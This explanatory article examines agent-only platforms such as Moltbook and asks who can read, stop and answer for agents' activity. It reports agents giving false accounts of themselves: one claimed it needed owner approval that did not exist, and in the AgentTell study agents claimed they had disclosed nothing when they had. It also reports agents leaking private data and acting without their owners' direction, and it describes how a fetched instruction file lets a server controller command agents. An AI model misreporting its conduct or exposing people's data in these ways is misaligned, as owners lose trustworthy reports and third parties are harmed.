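# Should Platforms Built Only for AI Agents Be Permitted to Operate?

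## What is a platform for AI agents only, and how does it work?

An agent-only platform is an online service where only AI agents are allowed to post, whether or not people can read the posts. The best known is Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bought it six weeks later. Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts grouped into topic communities, replies shown beneath them, and votes affecting how high each post appears. The accounts belong to AI agents, and a slogan on the homepage welcomes humans as observers.

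Whether the law should permit such services depends partly on who can read the traffic, who can cut it off, and who is named as responsible for it. Moltbook involves people more than its slogan suggests, and more than some lesser-known services do.

### Agents, owners and OpenClaw

A language model on its own produces text when somebody asks for it. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as reading files, sending messages or posting on a website, without a human command for each one. Its owner is the person or company that sets it up, instructs it and gives it access to accounts and files.

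Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. He published it in November 2025 as Warelay and later renamed it Clawdbot. In January, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), he changed the name to Moltbot, and three days later to OpenClaw. The name "Moltbook" dates from when the program was called Moltbot.

OpenClaw runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. The language model usually runs elsewhere. OpenClaw sends text to Claude, GPT, Gemini or another model and acts on the reply. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into a gateway, skills and a heartbeat. The gateway handles connections and runs tools. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with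 code, that an agent loads to do something new. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist.

A few more plain text files shape how the agent behaves. SOUL.md holds its personality, AGENTS.md its operating rules, and MEMORY.md what it should carry over from earlier sessions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, for roughly 400 sessions each. In one part of the experiment, they varied only SOUL.md. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for the agent told to speak rarely and 261 for the agent told to explain things. One agent per personality is a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

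*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that these files stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook cannot access them. So the operator (the company or person that runs the platform) sees what an agent posts but not what its owner asked it to be.

### One agent's way through Moltbook

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the process for joining Moltbook as it stood two days after launch. An owner copied a line from the homepage and pasted it into her chat with her agent. The line was an instruction to read a file named skill.md on Moltbook's site and follow it. The agent then fetched the file, which contained commands for saving it in the agent's skills folder, along with a heartbeat file and a messaging file. It also contained commands for opening an account,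 reading and writing posts, commenting, and creating new communities, which Moltbook calls submolts.

The agent then registers through Moltbook's API, the interface that programs use in place of buttons and forms. Registration takes one web request and requires no proof of identity, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so anything that can send such a request can open an account. The agent now has an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as that account.

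The agent also sends its owner a claim link. Once the owner confirms by email and publishes a post on X, the agent is verified, meaning that a human owner has claimed its account through the platform's checks. Most registered agents are unverified, either because their owners did not finish these steps or because they never had an owner. In June 2026 the site listed 206,839 verified agents among 2,895,874 registered ones, about 7%. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Verification is also limited evidence that a real person owns the agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at 106,916 X accounts with links to Moltbook agents and found that 71% had neither a profile picture of their own nor a description. The median account had no followers.

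The agent keeps coming back because the skill has it add an instruction to its own heartbeat list: fetch the file heartbeat.md from Moltbook and follow it. The interval between visits was four hours or more at launch, but Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes on 5 February. Because the agent fetches a fresh copy of the file on each visit, whoever controls Moltbook's server can change every participating agent's routine within the hour. Willison immediately saw the danger that the arrangement's safety depends on the honesty of the site's owner and the quality of its security.

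On a typical visit, an agent looks through the feed and may comment on a post or write its own. It can also vote, follow other agents and send them direct messages. Upvotes add to an agent's karma, a public score. Agents do all of this through the API, and there is no visible "post" button for people. However, the essay *Best Of Moltbook* notes that a human can ask an agent to post for them, even word for word.

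Much of what looks like social behaviour on the site results from the wording of the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with 40 days of activity. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was only in a reference file. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents explicitly to upvote and not to post merely because time had passed. Upvotes on comments rose by about 10% and daily posts fell by 48%, although the data cover only a few days after the change.

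Another of their comparisons is less reliable. On 8 February Moltbook limited each agent to 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours, and the paper credits the limit with an 88% drop in first-day activity. But newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the limit. Either Moltbook didn't fully enforce the limit or the researchers counted days differently. A surge of bulk posting in the same week also makes the limit's effect harder to isolate.

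The last step is a test meant to keep humans out, the reverse of the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Moltbook introduced it in February. An agent that submits a post must solve a lobster-themed maths problem, written in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the test in the instruction file of 25 February, but it was probably running earlier, because the press had described it a week before and many older posts already carried a "verified" label.

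The test is easy to defeat, since a person can write a script that passes the puzzle to a model. The share of posts flagged as spam also rose from 8.3% to 15.6% in the week after 25 February, though Moltbook had also loosened its rules on following other agents, so it is hard to isolate the test's effect. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which draws on data up to the end of March, treats Moltbook as a site that does not verify whether an agent is acting alone. "Agents only" is a rule of the site, and how many accounts follow it is disputed.

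### From launch to Meta, and after

The site grew very fast at first. Willison's screenshot of 30 January shows 32,912 agents. On other social media, people widely shared posts in which agents appeared to notice their human audience and propose moving somewhere private. A cryptocurrency token named MOLT rose by more than 1,800% in a day. Schlicht said that he had written none of the site's code and had directed an AI assistant to produce it. He had also handed most of the site's operation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg. In an NBC interview relayed by Mediafax's *Moltbook*, he said that the agent welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned accounts, and that he did none of this himself. Within days, the security firm Wiz found that outsiders could access the site's database, including API keys, as Fortune (2026) reported.

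Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. By then Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and over 13 million comments.

Far fewer agents use Moltbook than have registered, and by October 2026 the site was much smaller than the February headlines implied. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers Moltbook from 27 January, which it gives as the site's creation date, to 6 October 2026. It counts 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents, around 6% of the number the site had registered by June. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. Only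 a few tens of new agents a day now start posting or commenting, but the site still gets about 10,000 new posts a day.

Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, not Meta, and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the software, which remains open source. The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. Because the software is separate from Moltbook, closing the site would not stop the agents. They run on their owners' machines, using code that anyone may copy, and could still write to one another elsewhere.

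### Other places where agents write to agents

Enthusiasts have documented more than 130 platforms for agents, many of them short-lived, according to *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026). Many copy human services. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) pairs MoltX with X, MoltOverflow with the programmers' help site Stack Overflow, and 4claw with the message board 4chan. Agents post anonymously on 4claw, while The Colony hosts longer, more reflective writing. What agents do on some platforms also affects their owners' lives. On MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, agents act for their owners, and a student named Jack Luo discovered that his agent had made him a profile and was screening matches without his explicit direction.

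Private messaging services, unlike forums, have no public feed for visitors to read. Moltline, for example, is a skill that lets agents claim a handle and write to one another directly. Each agent's identity depends on the kind of cryptographic key that cryptocurrency wallets use, and its messages go into an encrypted database on the machine where it runs. The database's name suggests that Moltline uses XMTP, a messaging network that advertises end-to-end encryption for agents, which means that only the participants in a conversation can read it. Moltbook also has direct messages, but it stored them in the operator's own database, where the operator and, for a while, others could access them.

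A third arrangement, for businesses, is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol, or shared set of rules, for messages between agents. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it over that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open software projects. By then, more than 100 technology companies had declared support. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another company's agent reads the card, proves that it has permission, and sends a structured request. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might ask a supplier's agent for a quote.

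Fareground's *agent-messaging*, which describes a rival protocol to A2A, contrasts A2A with open-ended conversation because under A2A the agent that offers a service can answer requests but cannot start an exchange. Fareground is promoting a product, so its list of A2A's shortcomings deserves some caution. The contrast is still useful because A2A has no meeting place or central operator. Strictly speaking, A2A is not an agent-only platform, although it also carries messages between programs with no person in between.

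### Three meanings of "human oversight"

When people say these services run "without human oversight," they may mean that nobody can read what the agents say, that nobody can stop it, or that nobody is responsible for it. A service can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The table classifies each kind of service by its design, and the last row assumes an ordinary link between two companies.

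| Kind of service | Can people read it? | Can people stop it? | Does a person answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forums such as Moltbook | Yes, except direct messages | Yes: the owner can switch off the agent, and the operator can remove posts and accounts | Partly: claimed agents have an owner on record, unclaimed and anonymous ones may not |
| Encrypted private messaging | Only the participants, and owners who hold the keys | The owner can switch off the agent; nobody in the middle can screen messages by content | Only if someone can connect a key to a person |
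| Business protocols such as A2A | The companies at either end | Yes: either company can disconnect its agent | Usually the companies that deploy the agents |

Moltbook is fairly open to readers, more so than most chat services for humans. People can also stop agents from using it. An owner can delete the Moltbook entry from the agent's heartbeat list, and the operator can withdraw API keys, as it did for every agent after the database exposure, or edit the checklist that the agents fetch. An intruder who controlled the server could use the same checklist to give the agents orders. Although the operator can intervene, a person may not be the one doing so, since by Schlicht's own account a program moderated the platform in its early days.

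These platforms are weakest at establishing who is responsible for what an agent does. *When Agents Talk* (2026) observes that harmful activity on Moltbook need not reflect the agent's own intentions, because an owner can write configuration files that make it spread spam or manipulate others. The owner is then the person to find, but Moltbook may have only an email address and an empty X account to identify them, and possibly not even those if the agent is unclaimed. Moltline's identity file for each agent contains only a wallet address and a handle.

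## How far do the agents on these platforms act without people?

Suppose an agent on Moltbook posts a damaging lie about a company. If its owner dictated the post, a person has published the lie indirectly and can be held responsible for it. If the owner neither asked for such a post nor saw it, it is harder to say who is responsible, because the owner, the operator and the maker of the language model all contributed but none of them chose the words.

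Arguments about Moltbook often conflate whether a human wrote a post, whether a human set its aim, and whether a human checked it before it appeared. For example, an owner can tell an agent to promote her business, then let it write and publish posts that nobody checks. Neither "autonomous" nor "fake" describes such posts well.

### The people behind the accounts

In its first week Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the exposed database, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site did not limit the registration rate. Somebody seems to have done this on a large scale, since Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, a Bangladeshi newspaper article that draws on the BBC, reports one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 of the accounts traced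 back to a single address. If one owner held all of those, the other owners had an average of about 59 agents each.

The ratio of 88 to 1 is a poor guide to the agents that post, because most registered accounts never have. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, gathered posts and comments from about 182,000 agents up to mid-June and found that 97% of them carried the X handle of an owner. Only about 7% of all registered agents are verified, so the millions of unclaimed accounts are mostly silent, and nearly every agent that posts has at least an X account behind it. The researchers also listed 845 long-running agents for their survey, and each had a different X account.

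An X account does not reliably identify a person, because one person can hold several and many of the linked profiles are nearly empty. When Lai and colleagues looked up 1,494 of the handles in August, 213 belonged to accounts that X had suspended or that their holders had renamed or deleted, so nobody could trace the owners through those handles anymore.

### Did people write the posts?

Humans could post on Moltbook as agents. Wiz found that this took only one basic web request, and a Wired reporter also posted as an agent. Anyone with a stolen key could post as the agent it belonged to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that they could edit or delete that agent's posts too. The name on a post from the early weeks is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it.

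Fortune quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that Moltbook could not tell an AI from "just a human with a script", and that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots. His evidence supports the first statement better than the second. It shows that people could write posts and that some ran many accounts, but not how many of the posts people wrote. The bots in those fleets were also still programs, whoever owned them.

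On 6 February, MIT Technology Review ran an article headlined "Moltbook Was Peak AI Theater", which gave a name to the suspicion that the site's startling posts were a human performance. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the article among its references. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to test this suspicion in detail. He reasoned that an agent running on its heartbeat timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by hand will post at irregular times. For each account he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.06.

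Li covered the first fourteen days and could score 9,838 authors. He classed the 15.3% who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% who scored above 1.0 as human-influenced, leaving 29.9% in between. He then looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly regular account. Three of the themes (machine consciousness, the lobster religion "Crustafarianism" and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular posters. He also attributed the anti-human manifestos to people, mainly because their share of posts fell sevenfold after a shutdown in early February. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's suggestions for posts. He left the sixth theme, a private agent language, undecided.

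This is good reason to distrust the famous screenshots, but much weaker support for the 54.8% figure as a measure of human authorship. Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and he had to exclude the 82% of authors who had posted fewer than five times. The timer only wakes an agent, which may then decide that it has nothing to post, so an agent left alone can still post at irregular intervals. A person can also schedule prompts, so regular posting doesn't rule out human influence. "Human-influenced" covers both an owner who dictates a post word for word and one who types "write something about consciousness".

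Li's main validation used Moltbook's shutdown of about 44 hours. Moltbook reset every agent's key, and Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular posters, against 36.9% overall. He takes this to confirm that people were directing those agents. Elsewhere in the paper, he explains a rise in regular posters after the restart by saying that scheduled agents came back before people did. The two explanations contradict each other, and the second is hard to reconcile with a reset that required every owner to restore access by hand.

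The argument about viral themes has similar gaps. Li treats the polish of an early post on consciousness and the absurd humour of the post that founded the religion as signs of a human author, but language models can produce both. The drop after the shutdown is ambiguous because posts about "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes those posts to the platform.

Results of this kind also depend heavily on the criteria for calling an account automated. Like Li, Lai and colleagues looked for regular timing, but they used a different test and counted comments as well as posts. They excluded new accounts, accounts with repeated long silences and accounts with fewer than ten items. Of the remaining 38,199 accounts, 30,076 (79%) met their test for regularity, compared with Li's 15.3%. The samples differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and neither can be taken as the share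 of agents that act alone.

### Who set the aims?

The evidence that people set the agents' aims is stronger. *When Agents Talk* describes a Moltbook agent as closer to a programmable persona than to an independent actor, because of the files its owner writes. A person can even choose to have an agent post without asking. In one of the configurations Wilson and colleagues used, the rule file grants the agent "FULL autonomy" and instructs it not to wait for human input.

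Lai and colleagues interviewed eleven owners in July and August 2026, and their accounts show how much the aims vary:

- One owner ran his agent to promote his business. By the agent's own description, the strategy was to raise a problem in conversation and mention the product only when another agent asked. The owner had little interest in the content of the posts, provided that they brought in karma and Moltbook did not treat them as spam.
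- Another built an agent around his investment analysis. Each post had to open with a current event and move on to a historical precedent, a named thinker and a closing question.
- A third deliberately gave his agent no task. He talked with it at length about books and ideas, then waited to see what it would do.

Owners also keep adjusting their agents. In a survey of 53 owners by the same researchers, 94% had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. Roughly half had supplied material of their own. These owners were unusually engaged, and the sample leaves out people who installed the Moltbook skill and then forgot about it. The researchers invited only owners whose agents had been active for weeks and wrote unlike other agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer.

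Some studies credit the agents with more independence. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), relying on earlier papers, says that they communicate and organise without continuous human guidance. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) likewise describes most agents as running on schedules, with occasional guidance from some owners. Both statements can be true even if people set the agents' goals, because an agent can pursue a goal without continuous guidance. Of the 68,228 posts that *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* collected, 58% were automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The people behind these posts probably did not type them one by one, but plainly hoped to make money from them.

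Some of the best-connected accounts also have commercial aims. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* ranks agents by betweenness, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path linking two others. The top-ranked account presents itself as a cultural publication covering fashion, music and art. Others near the top offer to launch tokens for agents or to pass on tips in cryptocurrency.

The platform's operator also gives agents aims of its own. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Moltbook, in its instruction file, urges each agent to "be the friend who shows up". They found no reward or practical motive for taking part, and conclude that agents visit, comment and post largely because the text they are given contains instructions to do so. An agent may therefore socialise all day on the operator's instructions, even if its owner never mentioned socialising.

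### Did anyone check the posts first?

As far as anyone can tell, the agents usually act without a person directing each post or comment. De Marzo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully verify how autonomous the agents are, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people control each interaction. In the most extreme case, on 5 February, four accounts posted more than 118,000 comments in one day, more than any person could have read before they appeared. Where several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart, and Ning Li infers that one person ran all four. He also found their comments more varied than usual, which he admits is evidence against a single operator.

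Careless errors also suggest that some comments are posted without a person checking them. In October, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) found 651 comments containing what looked like leaked instructions or drafts. Some began with a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment, which an owner would probably have deleted if they had read the text before it was posted.

Some owners use code instead of people to check what their agents post. The agent built for investment analysis reported that most of its drafts are never posted, because fixed rules block any that mention trades or break the required structure. These rules do control what the agent posts, but they catch only problems the owner anticipated.

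An agent's answer about whether somebody supervises it is unreliable. Lai and colleagues had owners put four standard questions to their agents and return the answers unedited. One agent replied that it could not post a reply on Moltbook without its owner's approval. Its owner told the researchers that no such step existed and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. Moltbook's records would not have settled the matter either, because they don't show whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

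### Do the agents change one another?

Holding an owner responsible is easier to defend if the agent keeps behaving roughly as the owner set it up to. If other agents can change its behavior, it may end up acting in ways the owner never asked for. Several large studies bear on this, although none was designed to settle who is responsible.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes how an agent behaves. They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the posts from one day to the next. The average post hardly changed after the opening burst, but individual posts stayed very different from one another, so the site was not converging on a single topic. They also found that individual agents ignored the community's feedback and did not adapt to the agents they interacted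 with.

The phrase "profound individual inertia", which appears in discussion of Moltbook, seems to combine "strong individual inertia" from this paper's abstract with "profound inertia" from its list of findings. In the paper, "inertia" means that an agent's topics come from its underlying model or initial prompt rather than from social contact. It does not mean that agents are inactive or that people are secretly writing for them. The study could not have detected secret human authors, because it assumes that there are no humans in the loop. If an owner rewrote an agent's instructions, the change would look as though it came from the agent.

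Zerhoudi and colleagues measured whether agents hold conversations at all. They analysed 1.31 million posts from the first 40 days:

- 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, whereas on Reddit the original poster takes part in roughly 30 to 40% of threads.
- 3.3% of interactions were mutual, against 22 to 60% on human platforms.
- 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them, according to an automated classifier.

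They conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network without the function. But the numbers come from agents following one particular checklist, and a different one might produce better conversation. The data also make threads look flatter than they were, because the crawler missed some nested replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in 85.6% of conversations no reply ever received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with 25 or more comments, reconstructed them more fully, and found that 13.2% were completely flat.

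A similar figure, credited to Jing Wang, is that 93% of posts on Moltbook go unanswered. This is probably a mistake. Ning Li cites earlier work that found over 93% of *comments* received no reply, which is much less surprising, since most comments on any forum get no reply. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, about 56% of posts had no comments.

De Marzo and colleagues, who had the largest dataset, found that agents on Moltbook collectively behave like human users in many respects. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract little, and interest fades at a familiar rate, with a ten-hour-old post gaining comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Upvotes on Reddit grow roughly in proportion to the size of a discussion, but on Moltbook a discussion ten times larger brings only about six times the upvotes (a scaling exponent of 0.79). The researchers tested four explanations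 for this difference and rejected all of them.

These patterns cannot show whether the writers were agents or people pretending to be agents, because human crowds produce most of them too. The researchers also removed posts that bots had flooded with spam. Those were under 1% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those stored, so the patterns describe only what remained.

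The studies disagree about how much agents influence one another. De Marzo and colleagues think that agents follow majorities and gravitate to popular content, which would be surprising if agents ignored feedback. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 34 of the 50 owners who answered the question said other agents' reactions affected their own agents quite a bit or a great deal. But owners of distinctive agents may be keen to see development in them, and their impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison of posts. It is plausible that agents copy what is popular at the moment without changing in any lasting way, though nobody has shown this directly.

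Lai and colleagues add that agents left running tend to repeat themselves. They measured how much an agent's posts within a week differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical text and about 0.89 is typical of two unrelated Reddit posts. Agents active for at least eight weeks averaged 0.49, against 0.79 for Reddit users, and an agent's posts usually became more alike as it aged. One owner noticed that his agent, which he had assigned the topic of food affordability, kept responding to the same things, so he broadened its topic to finance. The study suggests that people remain a source of new material long after setup, but it cannot prove that such interventions keep agents varied, because the owners also used different models and gave their agents different tasks.

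### Moltbook in October 2026

Moltbook has changed since much of this research was done. On 1 October, it listed 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them verified. Exame analysed 24,538 posts, sampled at four fixed times a day since the launch, and compared the viral phase with the period from June to September.

| Share of sampled posts | Viral phase | June to September |
|---|---|---|
| From the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
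| Mentioning consciousness or existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Mentioning Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| About building and running agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| About security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

The figures on topics are rough because Exame sorted posts by keywords in the title and first 500 characters. Ning Li also used keywords but found Crustafarianism in only about 0.5% of posts before the shutdown, so the two must have counted very different things. The concentration figure matters more here and does not depend on keywords. Half of what a visitor now reads on Moltbook comes from ten accounts, so an investigator could start with those ten instead of millions.

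Exame does not establish whether the accounts it examined belong to ten different people. Three of them posted about every three minutes, far more often than the public limit of one post per half hour, and it is unclear whether Moltbook had exempted them or stopped enforcing the limit. Such regular timing is strong evidence of a schedule, but it does not show who chose the subjects. One account, vina, averaged 410 posts a day, so an owner who spent one minute checking each post would need almost seven hours a day.

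## Where does personal data go when agents talk to one another?

An owner who has no time to read her agent's posts cannot know whether one of them mentions her family. People who object to agent-only platforms often complain that personal data moves around on them and nobody answers for it. The complaint is easier to assess as four questions about a given piece of data:

- Does anyone know what the agent sent?
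- Does anyone know who received it?
- Does anyone know the purpose?
- Can anyone get it deleted?

A "no" to any of these questions does not prove that somebody was harmed or that a law was broken, and naming a responsible person does not turn it into a "yes". The January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), which survives in a copy hosted outside the site, made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring their agents. But a program cannot pay compensation or reply to a complaint. Days after Meta bought the site, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents' actions, Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider. An injured person can now approach the agent's owner, but the new terms do not help the owner find out who copied the post or erase the copies.

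### Chatbots, agents and platforms

CIPPIC's *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine*, an opinion article from a Canadian internet-law clinic, contrasts agents with chatbots. A chatbot user types a question and gets an answer, so the data flow is contained, visible and started by the user. An agent works on a timer, with the full privileges of its owner's computer account. In the article's example, an owner asks an agent only to schedule a meeting, but the agent reads medical information in an email attachment, labels it and contacts third parties.

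Chatbot users also share other people's personal data, such as letters they paste in, and the text usually goes to the company that runs the model. The bigger difference between chatbots and agents is who selects the data. A chatbot user chooses the text she pastes, so she can say what she sent and why, whereas an agent chooses from everything it can access, and its owner may never learn what it chose.

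This argument applies to agents in general, since an agent with no Moltbook account could still email the attachment to the wrong person. In CIPPIC's second example, which involved no agent-only platform, the security firm Knostic found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was loading files of keys and tokens without explicit permission. An agent-only platform adds an audience of strangers and a standing instruction to keep talking to them.

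### A constructed example

This example is invented, although each step relies on something that Moltbook or OpenClaw agents can do.

Ruth, a translator, lets her agent read her email so it can manage her calendar. Her brother Daniel writes that he has chemotherapy every Thursday until June, and asks her to collect his children from 14 Alder Road. The agent blocks out her Thursday afternoons. That evening, a timer prompts it to visit Moltbook, where it writes a post about handling clashing appointments. In the post, it says that its human keeps Thursdays free because her brother is having chemotherapy and she collects his children from 14 Alder Road. Another agent saves the whole post in its memory file as a scheduling tip.

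Nobody attacked anything, and the post is on topic. It doesn't name Daniel, but the agent's profile displays Ruth's X handle, so a curious reader could probably work out who her brother is. Daniel has never used Moltbook and has no reason to look there.

The table applies the four questions to Daniel's details, assuming that the platform's database is secure.

| Where the details are | Does anyone know what was sent? | Who received it? | For what purpose? | Can anyone get it deleted? |
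|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's inbox | Yes, Ruth and Daniel | Ruth and her agent | Collecting the children | Yes, Ruth |
| Her agent's working text | Only if Ruth checks its logs | The model company she chose | Whatever task the agent is doing | Partly, under that company's terms |
| The Moltbook post | Only once a person reads it | Nobody has a full list | No person chose one | Yes, the post itself |
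| Moltbook's database | Staff could look | Staff and hosting companies | Running the site | Promised, but doubtful in practice |
| Other agents' working text and memory | Only owners who look | Nobody has a full list | Whatever each agent does next | Only by each owner separately |
| Those agents' model companies | Probably not | Only by asking every owner | Producing the next reply | Not by Ruth or Daniel directly |
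| Copies of the public feed | Anyone who searches them | Known for published copies only | Research, or anything else | At best, from the next version |

If the agent had sent a private message instead, Ruth could find out which agent received it, but she could not see what that agent did with it.

### From the inbox to the post

OpenClaw runs on the owner's device and has direct access to her files, Fortune reported. The security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by CIPPIC, also lists login credentials, browser history and every folder on the system. The agents that visit Moltbook often have other jobs. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes them as personal assistants and coding agents that also socialise, so the agent that reads Ruth's mail may also write posts for strangers to read. An owner can avoid much of the risk by using a separate agent for Moltbook that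 has no access to private files.

When the agent opens Daniel's email, the email becomes part of its working text, which is everything the language model receives with a request, such as instructions, recent messages and file contents. Unless Ruth runs the model on her own computer, the company that runs it receives Daniel's diagnosis before the agent writes any post. Ruth at least chose that company and has an account with it.

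Whether the email still affects the agent in the evening depends on how Ruth set up the agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. If that is true of Ruth's agent, it would have to come across the appointment again. But agents can keep information between sessions in MEMORY.md, so the description cannot hold for every agent.

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) measured how often agents disclose their owners' private details on a simulated site modelled on Moltbook. The study took 2,533 agent personas from real Moltbook introductions and gave each one an invented owner with about 97 private facts on subjects such as health, money and work. The agents ran on three OpenAI models and used the site for 25 simulated days, and nobody tried to extract information from them. Another language model then compared each of the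 111,209 posts and replies with the owner's profile and flagged about 2,500, or a little over 2%, for revealing private details. Basic identity details were the most common (1,496 items), followed by employment (921), scheduling (812) and mental health (767).

The leak rate ranged from under 2% in communities about memory and agent tools to over 16% in the one for introductions. Replies leaked something 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't. The researchers call this social contagion. Agents may well copy one another, but the eightfold gap probably overstates the copying, because some threads invite disclosure anyway. A thread of introductions would collect personal details from everyone even if no agent copied another.

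Priyanshu and colleagues also tried telling agents not to disclose private information. They put single agents, running on seven models, into frozen versions of the site, most of them seeded with posts in which agents chatted about their owners. The instruction cut the number of GPT-5's posts and replies that leaked private information by 79%, from 2,296 to 482, but cut GPT-4o's by only 20%, from 2,624 to 2,102. So an owner's instruction can greatly reduce leaks, depending on the model, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

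The researchers call their rates an upper bound because the model that judged the posts may flag too much. Rates may also be lower in practice because each simulated agent had its owner's whole profile in its working text on every visit, whereas a real agent usually has to find such facts. The experiment measured only disclosures about owners, so it provides little evidence about people in Daniel's position.

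Two studies have searched public posts on the real site. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) scanned 2.66 million pieces of text from the site's first twelve days for patterns such as phone numbers and passwords. They masked 13,373 items, in about 0.47% of the texts. More than half (7,203) were cryptocurrency addresses, which people often publish to receive payments. The software also flagged 3,240 phone numbers, 2,176 email addresses, 541 US social security numbers, 140 passwords and 7 seed phrases, the lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. Some of these are surely false alarms, since the software checks the form of the text and cannot tell a real number from an invented one.

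Raw counts of exposed data can be misleading. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched 40 days of posts and comments and found 7,944 email addresses, but only 1,237 were distinct. All 204 apparent credit card numbers failed validation. None of the cloud-service keys they tried worked, although some were several days old by then and their owners may have cancelled them.

On these numbers, Moltbook posts contain some personal data, but not much for a site of that size. But neither search could have found the post about Daniel, because both looked for strings in fixed formats, and "her brother is having chemotherapy" has none. Brach and colleagues say their process removes names, but they list no patterns for names, street addresses or illnesses, so the post would probably enter their cleaned dataset word for word. None of these studies counted posts about third persons, and how often agents write them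 is unknown.

Ruth could ask her agent whether it has told anyone about Daniel, but she should not rely on the answer. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse the web for a user and can give away facts about that user through the options they select. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions that leaked something, the agent stated outright in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details. This happened with all six underlying models. A Moltbook agent makes its disclosures in writing, which may make them easier for it to report accurately, but an owner who wants to know what her agent sent still has to read the posts.

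### After the post goes up

Ruth would have to delete the post quickly, because the median time to a first comment was 34 seconds in the twelve days that Brach and colleagues covered. If she doesn't notice the post until breakfast, other agents will have had all night to read it.

The operator is best placed to say which agents saved the post. According to Moltbook's *Privacy Policy* (2026), another January document that survives in an unofficial copy, the site logged IP addresses, pages visited and times, and deleted these logs after 90 days. Until then, Moltbook could probably list the IP addresses of machines that had fetched the post, but the list would not include names or show which agents had saved anything.

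The saved copies are the hardest to remove because they sit in text files on other people's computers, which Moltbook cannot open. Moltbook controls the checklist that agents fetch on every visit, so in theory it could add a line telling them to erase anything they saved from a given post. But nobody could confirm that the agents had complied, and the request would draw attention to the post.

Each agent that read the post also passed it to whichever model company its owner uses. Moltbook's privacy policy lists three recipients of data (a hosting company, a database and X) but no model companies, which is understandable because the agents' owners choose those. But Daniel's diagnosis still ends up with an unknown number of firms that he has no account with, and how long they keep it depends on terms that other people accepted.

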